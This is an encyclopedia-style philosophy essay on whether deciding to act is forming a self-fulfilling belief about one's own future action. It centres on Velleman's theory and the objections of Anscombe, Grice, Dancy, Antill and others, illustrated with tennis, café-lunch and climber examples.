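# Whether deciding is forming a belief about one's own future action

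## Deciding, intending and predicting

Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something on purpose, disagree about whether deciding to do something is separate from believing that one will do it. The American philosopher J. David Velleman denies that the two are separate. He holds that a person who decides to do something comes to believe that she will do it, and that her belief helps to make itself true. This goes against the natural thought that the belief usually accompanies the decision but is distinct from it. Velleman built a theory of agency around his view, in which an agent is a system that holds back behaviour it does not understand and does what it expects of itself.

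An example shows what Velleman is denying. A tennis player says "I am going to lose the match" on two occasions. In March she has a sore knee and an opponent who has beaten her six times, and she thinks she has no chance. In June she could win easily, but her opponent is a friend who needs the ranking points, and she has decided to throw the match. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) starts from a similar pair of cases. On both days the player's view is that she will lose, and she can plan around it, for example by booking the early train home. But she would give very different reasons for that view. In March she would cite the knee and the six defeats, which make it likely that she will lose but give her no reason to lose. In June she would cite her friend's need for the points, which she sees as a reason to lose but which is not in itself evidence that she will.

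Deciding and predicting answer different questions, but the same fact can bear on both. As Hieronymi points out, a player may decide to throw a match because she expects to lose it anyway and wants to save her strength. If she expects to lose because her knee is sore, she uses that fact both to predict whether she will win and to decide whether to try.

In March, then, the player makes a prediction, which is a belief about what will happen, including what she herself will do, based on evidence that it is likely. In June she has made a decision, which is the event of settling whether to do something. A decision normally produces an intention, the lasting state of being settled on doing it. If she decides on Tuesday to lose on Saturday, she still intends to lose while she is asleep on Thursday night. Philosophers also speak of the intention with which someone acts (she hits the ball into the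 net with the intention of losing) and of doing something intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats the unity of these three uses as the main problem of the subject. The dispute over decisions is primarily about intention for the future, since that is the kind a decision normally produces.

### Anscombe on predictions and expressions of intention

Much of the later discussion descends from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which takes up the contrast between predictions and expressions of intention in its second section. Anscombe accepted that people can tell the two apart in practice. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* uses the sentence "I am going to fail this exam", which one student might say in despair and another because he means to hand in a blank paper. But Anscombe refused to rest an account of intention on this ability, because calling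 one remark a prediction and the other an expression of intention names the difference without explaining it.

Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, reads Anscombe as holding that an expression of intention describes the future act itself. She takes Anscombe to be attacking, in section 2, the explanation that only the despairing student is talking about the future, while the other reports his present state of mind. A distinction Anscombe draws in the same section supports this reading. When a player says "I am going to lose" as an expression of intention, her words can be false in two ways. She may be lying, because she has no intention of losing. Or she may mean what she says and then not lose, say because the friend she is playing twists an ankle and retires in the first set. If her words had reported only her state of mind, the accident could not have made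 them false, since she did have the intention when she spoke.

Anscombe defined "prediction" widely enough to include expressions of intention, along with orders ("The squad will assemble at six") and what she called estimates of the future. She rejected the view that an expression of intention is a prediction in the narrower, everyday sense, an estimate that the speaker would back with evidence. In her third section she argued that the difference lies in the justification, if any, that the speaker would give. She thought it useless to look inward for an experience that marks a person as intending.

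Anscombe also held that a creature can have an intention it cannot express. A cat stalking a bird, for example, intends to catch it. Aucouturier concludes that having an intention is not the same as having a description of one's act in mind. This is awkward for people who think intentions are beliefs, because they must either credit the cat with a belief about what it is going to do or deny that its purposeful stalking involves intention in the full sense.

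According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Anscombe's test is that a first-person statement about a future act expresses an intention, rather than a mere prediction, if the question "Why?" applies to it in the right sense. If a reporter asks the player in March why she is going to lose, she will mention her knee, which is evidence that she will lose. In June an honest answer would mention her friend, which would give her reason for losing. "For no particular reason" would also count as an answer, so the test does not require a reason behind every intention. Anscombe saw a danger of circularity, because it is hard to say which sense of "Why?" is the right one without already relying on the idea of a reason for acting.

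### Two routes to one's own future

Hieronymi illustrates the contrast with an image she credits to *Freedom of the Individual* (1965) by Stuart Hampshire, another British philosopher of the period. In this image, a person can reach a view of her own future by two routes. One is to ask whether she will lose, a question she could ask about anybody and her friends could ask about her. She answers it from evidence that she is likely to lose, and she ends with an ordinary belief about herself. The other is to ask whether to lose. A friend can wonder whether she will lose, or whether she ought to, but cannot settle for her whether to lose. She answers this question from what she thinks counts in favour of losing, and she ends with an intention.

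She also ends up with a view of her future, but the picture doesn't specify what sort of view. Hampshire and Anscombe both thought that a person who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Anscombe called this knowledge, which the agent has without observing herself, "practical knowledge". But a philosopher can accept the two routes and still doubt that the second one leads to a belief.

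Philosophers even disagree about whether the routes start from two questions. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark argues that a person who decides is answering the question what she will do. A person can pose that question "receptively", as the player does in March, or "directively", as she does in June. If someone objects that the person who decides answers a separate question, the question what to do, Clark asks what that question is. Clark argues that it cannot be the question what she ought to do, since people often know what they ought to do before they decide to do it. And if it is the question whether she will do it, then it is not a separate question.

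Hieronymi accepts the two routes but denies that they belong to two separate standpoints. She can answer by distinguishing questions according to the reasons that bear on them. A player who decides to lose because of her friend's need treats that need as a reason to lose, without necessarily believing that it is one. By this criterion, whether to lose is a different question from whether one is likely to lose or ought to lose. Clark could accept that the reasons differ but take the difference to mark two ways of posing a single question. The match example does not settle the disagreement, because both of them can describe it.

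### Three positions on intention and belief

Whether deciding is forming a belief depends partly on what "belief" means. One can represent something as true without believing it, as when one imagines it or assumes it for the sake of argument. Clark therefore defines believing something as representing it as true in a way that makes one mistaken if it is not true. A person who assumes for the sake of argument that the bank is closed makes no mistake if it turns out to be open. This definition does not mention evidence or how the belief was formed, so it allows for beliefs formed by making a decision.

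Strong cognitivism is the view that an intention to act is a belief that one will act. Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold it, as do Berislav Marušić and John Schwenkler in joint work. The view needs qualifying, because in March the player believed that she would lose but did not intend to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone takes intending to be only believing, and its survey lists what various writers add. In his early work Velleman required that the belief be self-fulfilling and motivated by a desire for its fulfilment. Setiya requires that the belief have the power to guide and motivate the act. Marušić and Schwenkler treat the belief as the conclusion of practical reasoning, the reasoning by which a person works out what to do.

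Donald Davidson, whose essays shaped the field in the 1960s and 1970s, thought the strongest argument against identifying intentions with beliefs about one's own future actions was that reasons for intending to do something are generally quite unlike reasons for believing that one will do it. Velleman responds by claiming that practical reasoning is itself a kind of theoretical reasoning, that is, reasoning about what is the case.

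Weak cognitivism is the view that intending to act entails believing that one will, though the intention is not itself that belief. Clark, who defends this view, offers the comparison that a planet must orbit a star, but the star is not part of the planet. He distinguishes the intention from the belief because what a person goes on to do can show that her belief was false, but not that her intention was. When the friend retires hurt and the June player wins, her belief that she would lose turns out false, but her intention to lose is only unfulfilled. H. P. Grice had earlier defended a version on which a person infers from the state of her will and what she knows of her abilities that she will act. Clark rejects the inference and thinks that in deciding one forms the belief directly.

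Noncognitivism about intention is the view that one can intend to act without believing that one will. Its best-known defenders, Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul, group intentions with desires and preferences. Bratman adds that intentions have a special role in planning. Someone who intends to do something tends not to reconsider whether to do it, and reasons about how to do it. He thinks she can do all this while doubting that she will succeed.

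In a case of Paul's, Anna reflects on what her love affair is doing to her children and her reputation, and decides to end it. But her passion is so strong, and her home life so stifling, that she is never going to try. Paul suggests that Anna has made the decision without ever having the intention, so we can say only that a decision *normally* produces an intention. Clark uses the case against strong cognitivism, arguing that Anna believes, with no sign of uncertainty, that she will end the affair, yet does not intend to, so the belief is not enough for intention. This objection works well against a cognitivist who thinks the belief alone suffices. It is less clear that it works against Setiya, who could reply that Anna's belief cannot guide or motivate anything she does, and so is not the kind of belief he means.

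### Action and mere activity

Velleman's interest in decisions comes from a wider question about what makes behaviour a person's own action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a family of theories that contrast full-fledged action with "mere activity", which is behaviour that is motivated and even purposeful but not fully the person's own action.

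A man reading a newspaper keeps eating peanuts from a bowl beside him. If someone moves the bowl a little, his hand still finds it. He likes peanuts, so the behaviour has a motive. But when his wife asks why he is finishing them, he says he didn't know he was. For Anscombe, this reply shows that the question "Why?" does not apply, and that what he was doing was not intentional under that description. If he had decided to empty the bowl so that he could wash it, his hand might have moved in just the same way, but he would have been finishing the peanuts intentionally.

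Christine Korsgaard and Velleman both explain this difference by saying that an action must have an author. For Korsgaard, behaviour has an author when it comes from the person as a whole, through procedures that organise her mind much as a constitution organises a state. Velleman appeals to self-understanding. The man who decides to empty the bowl knows what he is about to do and does it partly because he expects to, while the newspaper reader does not move his hand because of any such expectation.

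Velleman's theory raises three independent questions. The first is whether a decision is a belief, given that reasons for deciding seem so different from reasons for believing. The second is whether a system is an agent because it inhibits behavior it does not understand, or whether a mechanism could do this without anyone acting. The third is whether functional accounts, which define agency or action by the causal roles of a system's states, whatever the system is made of, miss what makes an action intentional. Anscombe would have said that they do, since she denied that an intention causes the act that carries it out.

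## The decision as a belief that makes itself true

Velleman set out his account of deciding in *Practical Reflection* (1989, reissued 2007) and in several papers from the same period. It relies on the fact that a person can get a true belief about her own behaviour in two ways. She can watch what she does and form a belief that matches it, or she can form the belief first and then do what she expects to do. According to a review of the book in the *Philosophical Review*, also titled *Practical Reflection* (1992), Velleman's thesis is that the desire for self-knowledge is the central motive in all human behaviour, and that people satisfy it mainly in the second way.

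On this account, a person who is deciding has motives for more than one thing she could do next, and she also wants to know what she is doing. Once she expects to do one of these things, she has a further motive for doing it, because if she did anything else she would not know what she was doing. She then does it, and her expectation turns out to be true. Her decision is the forming of the expectation, and her intention is the expectation itself, which she keeps until she acts or changes her mind.

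Velleman uses "intention" to mean what a person has decided on. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that he distinguishes this from the goal with which she acts. When the tennis player throws the match, she has decided to lose, and her goal is to help her friend.

Jonathan Dancy asked whether an agent wants to know what he is doing now or what he is going to do. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, answers that the agent wants to know what he is doing now, and makes sure of it by not doing anything until he knows he is going to do it. For example, a man who waits to cross the kitchen until he expects to fetch the scissors will know, while crossing it, that he is fetching the scissors.

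Velleman calls this sort of knowledge spontaneous. Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, contrasts it with knowledge of pain. A person with a stomach ache knows about it immediately, but the ache causes the knowledge. When she decides to act, the order is reversed, because the act was her own idea and the idea helps to bring it about. Ally finds this feature hard to pin down and sets it aside as mysterious. Velleman's account can be read as an attempt to remove the mystery by connecting the idea to the act through an ordinary desire to know what one is doing.

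### Choosing lunch

One of Velleman's examples is ordering lunch, where "you'll have whatever you say". Suppose a hungry woman in a café is choosing between lasagne and a salad. Her hunger is a motive for eating something, and either dish would satisfy it. She would enjoy the lasagne because it is a cold day, but she also has a motive for the salad, since heavy lunches make her sleepy and she has a long meeting at two o'clock. She thinks about the meeting and tells the waiter, "I'll have the salad."

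Expecting to order the salad has changed her situation, although it hasn't made the salad more appetising. Before she formed any expectation, neither dish would have surprised her. Now, if she found herself pointing at the lasagne, she would have to ask herself what she was doing. She wants to avoid that, so she has a motive for choosing the salad in addition to her wish to stay awake. The book describes the desire to know what one is doing as a disposition to undertake "only those actions which you're aware of expecting yourself to perform".

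The woman's expectation that she will eat a salad could not make her eat it by itself. In Velleman's view, reason regulates action, but other forces must already be driving it. If she had no appetite or other motive for eating, expecting to eat a salad would not give her one. And if she craved the lasagne badly enough, the extra motive from her expectation would presumably be too weak, and she would be wrong about what she was going to eat.

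The reviewer of *Practical Reflection* accepts that people often act so as to live up to their beliefs about themselves, but says they do so because of what those beliefs are about. A man who thinks of himself as generous may leave a large tip because he likes to be generous. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, makes a similar point about character, saying that thinking of oneself as shy or as interested in jazz can help to make one so. His account of deciding needs the stronger claim that an expectation about one's next act motivates that act regardless of its content, so that even expecting to have the salad gives one some motivation to have it.

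Some support for this comes from people who walk into a room and forget why they came, since they tend to stop until they remember. But the woman can also call the waiter back and order the lasagne without feeling confused. Velleman can say that she has replaced one expectation with another and so still knows what she is doing. That seems right, but then the desire for self-knowledge holds her to the salad only while she still expects to have it. It gives her no reason to keep that expectation rather than swap it for another that she could fulfil just as easily.

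The reviewer also questions whether one state can be both a prediction and an instruction. Velleman compares an intention to the remark "I'll have the salad", which tells the waiter what will happen and also instructs him to bring it about. The reviewer replies that the speaker first gives an instruction and then makes a prediction that takes the instruction for granted. By analogy, an intention would contain something like a command to oneself and a belief that follows from it. The waiter analogy is open to this reply, but in the café example the woman's belief is supposed to move her through her desire to know what she is doing. If it does, she doesn't need a separate command.

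### The three parts of the definition

Velleman, as quoted in Holton's *Velleman on Intention* (2009), defines an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that a person has because she desires its fulfilment, and that represents itself as an expectation of this kind.

Requiring the expectation to be self-fulfilling excludes ordinary predictions, such as the one the tennis player makes in March. If she loses then, her belief that she would lose did not contribute to the loss.

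Expecting to lose might discourage her so much that she plays worse, though, and she still wouldn't intend to lose. Holton gives a clearer case, an insomniac who believes that he will not go to sleep. The belief keeps him awake, and he recognises that it is self-fulfilling, but nobody would say that he intends to stay awake, because he doesn't want to. If he wanted to stay awake, say to listen for a sick child, and believed that he would because he wanted to, it would be much more plausible to say that he intended to.

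Even then, it might matter how the belief keeps him awake. Suppose he wants to stay awake and for that reason believes he will, but the belief works by making him anxious. If he understands all this, he meets the definition. Yet he seems to be using his anxiety as he might use an alarm clock, and the anxiety has the role that the desire for self-knowledge has in the café example. The definition properly captures Velleman's idea only when read together with his account of how the belief produces the act.

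The last requirement, that the expectation represent itself as what it is, excludes people who don't know that their belief brings about what they expect. Suppose a woman who badly wants a good night's sleep takes a pill that, unknown to her, contains only sugar. Because she wants to sleep, she believes too readily that she will. The belief calms her, and she sleeps. Her belief was self-fulfilling, and she held it because she wanted it to come true. But she thought the pill would put her to sleep, so from her own point of view she was only predicting what would happen.

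In a second set of notes, *Free Will XV*, Holton restates the idea by saying that an intention is the belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. He also says that an intention of the form "I will do it" is true just in case one does it. These two statements are not equivalent. Suppose the woman in the café decides on the salad, gets distracted and orders the lasagne, and then eats the salad after all because the kitchen has nothing else. Her belief was true by the second statement, since she had the salad, but false by the first, since she did not have it as a result of believing that she would. The first statement better fits both the definition and the thought that she never carried out her intention.

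A belief that represents itself is sophisticated, and Anscombe's cat probably does not have one when it stalks a bird. Velleman's reply to another critic, Alfred Mele, suggests that this would not trouble him much. He says he begins with the clearest cases of action, in which someone deliberates between possible futures and brings one about for a reason, and he admits that he never gets beyond them. He thinks these cases raise the hard problems and chewing gum does not. This choice of subject is defensible, but it limits the definition to the intentions of creatures that can think about their own beliefs.

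### Reasons as what makes an act intelligible

Velleman introduces his theory by comparing reasoning about what to do with looking at one's face in a mirror, where one is both trying to see the face and presenting it to be seen. He thinks people similarly try to understand their conduct, and make this easier by behaving in ways they can understand. So on his view, the thing to do is what would make sense, meaning what would be intelligible.

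This makes practical reasoning a kind of theoretical reasoning and gives Velleman his answer to Davidson's objection. The friend's need for the ranking points may not be evidence that the June player will lose, but if she did lose, it would explain why, and it would let her understand what she was doing as she hit the ball into the net. Velleman thinks this makes it a reason for her to lose. On his view, a reason for doing something is a consideration that would let the person know what she was doing, under a description that also explains why she was doing it.

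Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argues that practical reasoning cannot aim simply at doing whatever the reasons support. That aim is empty, because a person with only that aim has no way of recognising a reason. It would be like sending someone to hunt for "the quarry" without saying whether it is a fox or a deer. Intelligibility is meant to provide a way of recognising reasons.

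Velleman also hopes to settle a dispute about whether reasons depend on what a person wants. Bernard Williams called a reason "internal" if it counts as a reason for someone only because of inclinations he already has, and "external" if it counts as one regardless. If all reasons are internal, reason is the slave of the passions, as Hume claimed. If some are external, their defenders have to show why a person who doesn't care about them is irrational. Velleman thinks this is a false choice. In his view, reasons influence a person through his inclination to make sense of what he does. Anyone who acts has that inclination, so it is not one of the wants that vary from person to person.

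The view also covers reasons people give without mentioning a goal. A man might say that he is whistling because he is happy, or that he isn't having any wine because he doesn't drink. Velleman thinks that philosophers can recast some of these answers as means to an end only by distorting them, but that all of them make the behaviour intelligible. A critic could object that being happy explains the whistling without justifying it, since nobody had asked the man to defend himself. The wine is a better example, because "I don't drink" seems to settle whether to accept a glass.

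Velleman applies the idea even to formal decision theory, which requires, for instance, that someone who prefers soup to salad and salad to lasagne also prefer soup to lasagne. He argues that a person whose preferences obey such rules can always describe them as a coherent whole, and so can understand what she is doing when she acts on them. He thinks these arguments make his hypothesis worth exploring because of how much it would explain, but he does not claim that any of them proves it. Someone who already has another explanation for reasons, preferences and choice will find them less persuasive.

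### The exchange with Dancy

Dancy's critique, *On Knowing What One Is Doing* (2004), objects that if a reason is something that helps a person to know what he is doing, it is hard to see how there could be reasons not to do things. Velleman replies that a reason against doing something is a consideration that would make doing it harder to understand. In his example, Dancy is shopping for shoes he doesn't need, and the fact that he doesn't need them makes it harder to see why he is buying them. If Dancy asked himself "What am I doing?", the answer "buying shoes I don't need" would be accurate but unhelpful, because he was looking for a description that connected his action with his motives and circumstances.

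Dancy also asked about a torturer. When the torturer hears his victim's screams, he knows what he is doing, which is causing intolerable pain. The screams would therefore seem to be a reason for him to continue. Velleman answers that he never said a consideration becomes a reason by informing someone of the effects of his actions. The torturer learns from the screams what his actions do to the victim, but the screams do not explain why he is performing them.

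This deals with the torturer as Dancy described him. But suppose the torturer is cruel and enjoys hearing people scream. Then the screams, together with his enjoyment, do explain why he carries on, and on Velleman's account they look like a reason for him to do so. The same goes for a shopper who knows that he buys shoes whenever a deadline is near. "Buying shoes I don't need, as usual before a deadline" would answer his question. Velleman could consistently accept both results and say that a person may have a reason to do something cruel or silly, but readers who think a reason must show something good about an act will regard this as a defect in his account.

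According to Hazlett (2009), Velleman's later book *How We Get Along* compares acting for reasons with improvising on stage. The comparison makes this difficulty easy to see, because an improviser playing a villain does well by doing villainous things.

Dancy also objected that an agent can explain his action only by citing reasons in favour of it. If so, Velleman's account would be circular, since it defines a reason as something that explains the act. Velleman replies by distinguishing reasons why someone does something from reasons for doing it. Parkinson's disease can be the reason why a man trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. For Velleman, the relevant explanation cites whatever is already moving the agent before reason plays a part. In the café, the woman's worry about falling asleep already inclines her towards the salad. When she thinks of the worry, she sees why she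 would choose the salad, and this understanding inclines her towards it more strongly.

Velleman's answer avoids the circle, but the Parkinson's example raises a question about his view. The disease makes the trembling entirely intelligible, so why isn't it a reason to tremble? Presumably it isn't one because a reason must be able to influence what a person does by helping him to understand it, and the man's understanding of why he would tremble plays no part in producing the trembling.

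### What Velleman changed after 1989

According to *Practical Reflection*, a desire to know what one is doing motivates every decision. By 2000, when Velleman collected his essays under the title of his 1996 paper, he was writing about a constitutive aim, an aim that something must have to be the kind of thing it is. In his example, people kicking a ball around a field are playing football only if they are trying to outscore the other side. He allows that a player can try to lose, as the tennis player does in June, but he describes this as trying to fail in an attempt to win. If she gave up even that attempt, there would no longer be a match for her to lose. *The Possibility of Practical Reason* argues that action also has a constitutive aim and that there could be no reasons for acting without it. In the collection's introduction, however, Velleman rejected the 1996 paper's treatment of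 the subject as "tortured" and "unworkable".

Velleman also changed his mind about who has the aim of self-understanding. In the 2000 collection he said that it might belong to some system inside the agent rather than to the agent himself. He withdrew this as too hasty in 2004, prompted by the philosopher Nadeem Hussain. He argued that an agent can step back from his allergies and deplore them, but cannot step back in the same way from his drive to understand, because he would need that drive to reflect on it. Velleman concluded that, in functional terms, the inclination to make sense of what one does is the agent. He still held that the agent need not think of self-understanding as one of his goals. He also kept the idea of the self-fulfilling belief, that an agent who thinks he will do something is inclined to do it because he thinks so.

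The last change concerns the authority of reasons. Even if people cannot help trying to make sense of what they do, it does not follow that they ought to. Velleman had hoped to derive the standards that govern belief from natural facts about how belief works, but he abandoned this in 2004. Borrowing from Nishiten Shah, he suggested instead that people adopt the standard of truth for beliefs that their minds already tend to regulate for truth, and that adopting it makes them more intelligible to themselves. He thought people might adopt the standard of doing what makes sense in the same way. He admitted, though, that while almost everyone accepts that beliefs should be true, many philosophers think an act's intelligibility has nothing to do with whether it is the right thing to do.

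## What justifies a belief formed before its evidence exists

Before the woman in the café orders, her evidence does not settle what she will eat. A friend at the table who knew about her hunger, the cold day and the two o'clock meeting could only guess. If deciding on the salad means coming to believe that she will have it, she forms that belief with no better evidence than her friend has. She also wants it to be true, and believing something because one wants it to be true is wishful thinking, which is normally a fault.

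H. P. Grice raised this problem in "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971). He wrote that if decisions were beliefs, a decision would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and he thought such thinking is never licensed. On his inferential view, the woman's belief rests on evidence in the ordinary way, because she infers it from a state of will that includes no belief about what she will do.

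Velleman cannot use this solution, because on his account the belief has to help produce the act. If the woman infers what she will do from a will that is already made up, her belief only predicts what she will do, and something else moves her to order. Velleman therefore needs to explain how she can be entitled to a belief that she has not inferred from anything already settled.

### The licence to believe ahead of the evidence

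Velleman gives an explanation that the American philosopher Gilbert Harman had suggested in 1976. The woman knows that when she makes up her mind to order a dish, she almost always orders it. So she knows that if she came to expect to order the salad, her expectation would very probably be true. She also knows that she would have good evidence for it, because she would be aware of the expectation and could combine this with her past record. The evidence does not exist yet, since her expectation is part of it. But she can see in advance that she would never hold the belief without evidence, and Velleman concludes that she may therefore form it.

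The woman differs from an ordinary wishful thinker because forming her belief gives her evidence for it. A man who believes it won't rain on his daughter's wedding because he can't bear the thought of rain has no more evidence after forming the belief than before. Even so, the woman isn't justified in expecting to eat lobster if she knows the café doesn't serve it.

Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, finds two versions of the licence in Velleman's writings. The first justifies a belief if the believer will have evidence for it once she holds it, and the second if her holding it will make it true. The two versions differ in the case of the woman with the sugar pill. Her belief that she would sleep made itself true without her knowing it, and she had poor evidence for it, so the second version seems to license her belief and the first does not. The first is closer to the café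 case, where the woman knows that her expectation will be effective.

On the first version, the woman cannot reason that she *will* have evidence for expecting the salad and therefore may expect it, because she will have that evidence only if she does expect it. She can rely only on the weaker premise that she *would* have evidence if she expected the salad, which is equally true of the lasagne.

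### Whether the justification comes too late

A review of *Practical Reflection* in the *Philosophical Review* argued that the woman forms her expectation without justification. Even if the expectation is justified from the first instant she has it, that justification depends on her having formed it, so forming it comes first in logical order, though both happen at the same moment. On this view, only a fit with facts already in place can justify a belief, and a belief that shapes the facts cannot be justified by them.

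Velleman agrees that the belief comes before the evidence, but he disagrees about what the demand for evidence requires. He thinks it requires that nobody hold a belief without evidence, not that the evidence always come first. One reason for wanting evidence first is that people who form beliefs without it tend to form false ones. The woman has already dealt with that danger, so it is hard to see what she would gain by waiting. If she waited for her evidence to favour the salad before expecting to have it, she might wait a long time.

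The reviewer also argued that self-fulfilling expectations cannot be true. The act cannot make the expectation true, because the act depends on the expectation, whereas truth requires the expectation to depend on the act. The earlier causes of the expectation might make it true instead, if they guaranteed that she would order the salad. But then she could have expected the lasagne and been right only if those causes had been different, and Velleman holds them fixed when he says that she could have.

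This second argument fails because it confuses two kinds of dependence. In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) distinguishes what brings a state of affairs about from what makes a belief about it correct. The woman's expectation helps bring it about that she orders the salad, but whether the expectation is correct depends on whether she orders it. If she gets distracted and asks for the lasagne, she was wrong. Beliefs about things other than one's own actions can work the same way. If a bank fails because its customers all believe it will and withdraw their money, their belief was true.

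### The climber's leap

In an example from William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, a climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he is confident, his confidence will steady him and he will get across. As James wrote, "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself". If he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, and then fall.

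Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, compares an intention, as Velleman understands it, with the climber's attitude, which she calls faith. She describes this faith as wishful, because wanting to get across enables him to believe that he will, and self-fulfilling, because believing it enables him to get across. Both features appear in Velleman's definition of an intention. Langton mostly leaves aside the climber's lack of evidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection to the licence to form a belief before its evidence exists. A climber who knew that believing would ensure his success would meet Velleman's conditions for forming the belief, but it is doubtful whether he could form it, whether doing so would be rational, and whether the belief would be anything like an ordinary intention.

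James's climber does not meet those conditions. He has no evidence of his ability, so he doesn't know that confidence would get him across, and Velleman need not say that he is entitled to be confident. A climber would meet them if his guide had watched hundreds of people attempt this leap and truthfully told him that everyone who felt sure of landing had landed. If this climber became sure, it is hard to say what mistake he would be making. But it is also hard to see how he could become sure by reflecting that being sure would help.

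Holton separates these two worries, whether a person can form such a belief and whether he is right to, and offers a simpler case. A box contains a card that is whatever colour you believe it to be. If you believe it is red, you will be right, and the same goes for blue. Yet most people would have no idea how to begin believing either. People order lunch without this difficulty, which suggests that something besides self-fulfilment is helping them.

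Langton does not claim that faith is always irrational. She considers a man who believes in God because he wrongly supposes that believing in God makes God exist. On an externalist view, rationality requires a reliable connection between belief and truth, so his belief is irrational. On an internalist view, rationality depends only on what goes on in his mind, so his belief may be rational, since he is trying in his own way to believe what is true. The woman in the café does better on either view, because her expectations about what she will order do come true.

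Langton also doubts that an intention, as Velleman describes it, amounts to knowledge. Velleman thinks that a shopper puts butter in her basket partly because she has a background aim of knowing what she is doing. If you asked her whether she had that aim, she would probably say no. Langton thinks this makes her mistaken about why she acts, which is worse than not knowing. This objection counts more against Velleman's psychology than against the licence. The shopper needs to know that her expectation will be effective, and she can know that while being wrong about how it works, just as a driver can know that the brakes will stop the car while holding a false theory of brakes.

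### Knowing what one will do without evidence

Velleman and the reviewer both assume that knowledge of one's next act needs evidence, but they disagree about when the evidence has to arrive. Someone could reject that assumption. A person who has just decided to order the salad seems to know that she will order it by having made up her mind, much as she knows what she is thinking. She does not infer it by noticing that she expects to order the salad and recalling that such expectations usually come true, though a friend might reason that way about her. On this objection, Velleman wrongly treats her decision, once made, as one more fact about her from which anybody could predict her behaviour. He also has her form the belief before she acquires grounds for it, whereas a person who decides seems to respond to grounds she already has.

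Velleman could answer the first complaint by saying that evidence can support a belief even if the believer never consults it. For example, I may have excellent evidence that I live in a particular street without ever having reviewed that evidence. The second complaint is more serious, because the woman settles on the salad after thinking about her meeting, and the meeting is not part of the licence.

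The comparison with thinking is limited, because ordering a salad depends on things outside the mind, such as a waiter and a kitchen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often know what they believe without observation or inference, so beliefs formed without prior evidence can't all be unjustified. It leaves open whether this kind of knowledge extends beyond the mind. But it notes that what a person believes can depend on the world outside her. Many philosophers think, for example, that she can have beliefs about water only if she has had some contact with water. Yet she can know that she believes water is wet without investigating her surroundings. If she can know this much about the world without evidence, it is not obvious that she needs evidence to know what she is about to do.

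A more cautious response would weaken what the woman claims to know. If she believed only that she was setting about ordering a salad, and setting about it required only the intention to order it, having the belief would make it true. But her knowledge would then be trivial, and Anscombe warned against this way out. The woman takes herself to know that she will have the salad, and she plans her afternoon on that basis.

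### Beliefs that make themselves true without any action

If self-fulfilment is enough to license a belief, it should do so even when the believer isn't deciding on an action. Antill counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if holding it is enough to make it true. A patient's expectation that he will recover often makes recovery only somewhat more likely, in which case it doesn't count. But suppose a patient is strong enough that he will recover if he expects to, and will stay ill if he doesn't. Or suppose a millionaire will give a man a million pounds if the man believes he will be rich, and nothing if he doesn't. If both men know their situations, each can see that if he held the optimistic belief, it would be true and he would have evidence for it. Each therefore seems to have Velleman's licence to form it.

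*Epistemic freedom revisited* denies that such a belief is justified by being self-fulfilling. Antill argues that Velleman's reasoning confuses the aim of acquiring a true belief with the aim of believing what is true. Usually there is no practical difference. To show that I would be right to believe that the last train leaves at eleven, I have to show that it leaves at eleven. But the man with the eccentric benefactor can show that he would be right to believe that he will be rich, and equally right to believe that he won't, without showing which will happen. Nothing he knows settles whether he will be rich, so if believing aims at getting that question right, he has no ground for either answer.

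Someone who believes that two and two make four cannot be wrong, but she would be wrong if she disbelieved it, whereas the man would be right either way. Antill points out that a rule of evidence would be unusual if it allowed the same person, in the same circumstances, either to believe or to disbelieve something. Velleman accepts this result and thinks it explains why the future seems open to someone who is deciding, but most philosophers would see it as a sign that the man's reasoning has gone wrong.

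Velleman could reply that belief does aim at acquiring true beliefs. But Antill notes that in later work with Nishiten Shah, Velleman described the aim as believing something only if it is true, which seems to be the other aim. Another problem with the reply is that a person whose goal was to acquire true beliefs might reasonably accept one falsehood to gain several truths. Velleman could avoid this by applying the goal to one proposition at a time, but Antill finds it puzzling why anyone who valued acquiring true beliefs would limit the goal in that way.

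Antill also thinks the man could not believe he will be rich just because he wants the money. People can believe something only for reasons that seem to them to bear on whether it is true, and his wish for a million pounds doesn't seem to him to bear on that. This fits the example of the coloured card, where a cash prize for believing that the card was red would give you a reason to want the belief but wouldn't help you form it.

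These arguments are persuasive against the claim that self-fulfilment alone licenses belief, but Antill does not claim to have ruled out every other defence of self-fulfilling beliefs. The woman in the café knows that she would be right whichever dish she expected, and she also has reasons for wanting the salad. Whether a cognitivist can meet Antill's objection depends on whether those reasons can support a belief.

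### Practical reasons as reasons for belief

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, claim that practical reasons can justify a belief about one's own future action. In their view, every belief commits the believer to its truth, but only some beliefs have to rest on evidence. A person who believes that it will rain is trying to reflect a truth that does not depend on her, whereas a person who decides to have the salad makes it true that she will have it. Her belief is rational because of the practical reasoning that shows this truth to be worth creating. Velleman drew the same distinction between reflecting and creating the truth. Marušić and Schwenkler add that the second kind of belief properly rests on practical reasons, which differ from evidence.

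On their account, the woman's reasons for believing that she will have the salad have to show that having it is worthwhile. The benefits of holding the belief don't count. If her doctor offered her £50 to have the salad, the offer would be a reason for the belief, but an offer of £50 to *believe* that she would have it would not be. She can still use evidence, for example by checking that there is salad on the menu, but she uses it to work out what is worth doing.

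If Marušić and Schwenkler are right, the order of justification is no longer a problem, because the woman's reasons exist before she forms her belief and she forms it in response to them. Antill's objection also becomes much weaker, since the meeting is a reason to order the salad rather than the lasagne. But they have to reject the reviewer's premise that a belief is justified only by conforming to facts already in place. Anyone who finds that premise obvious will think that the woman's reasons justify ordering the salad, but not believing that she will order it.

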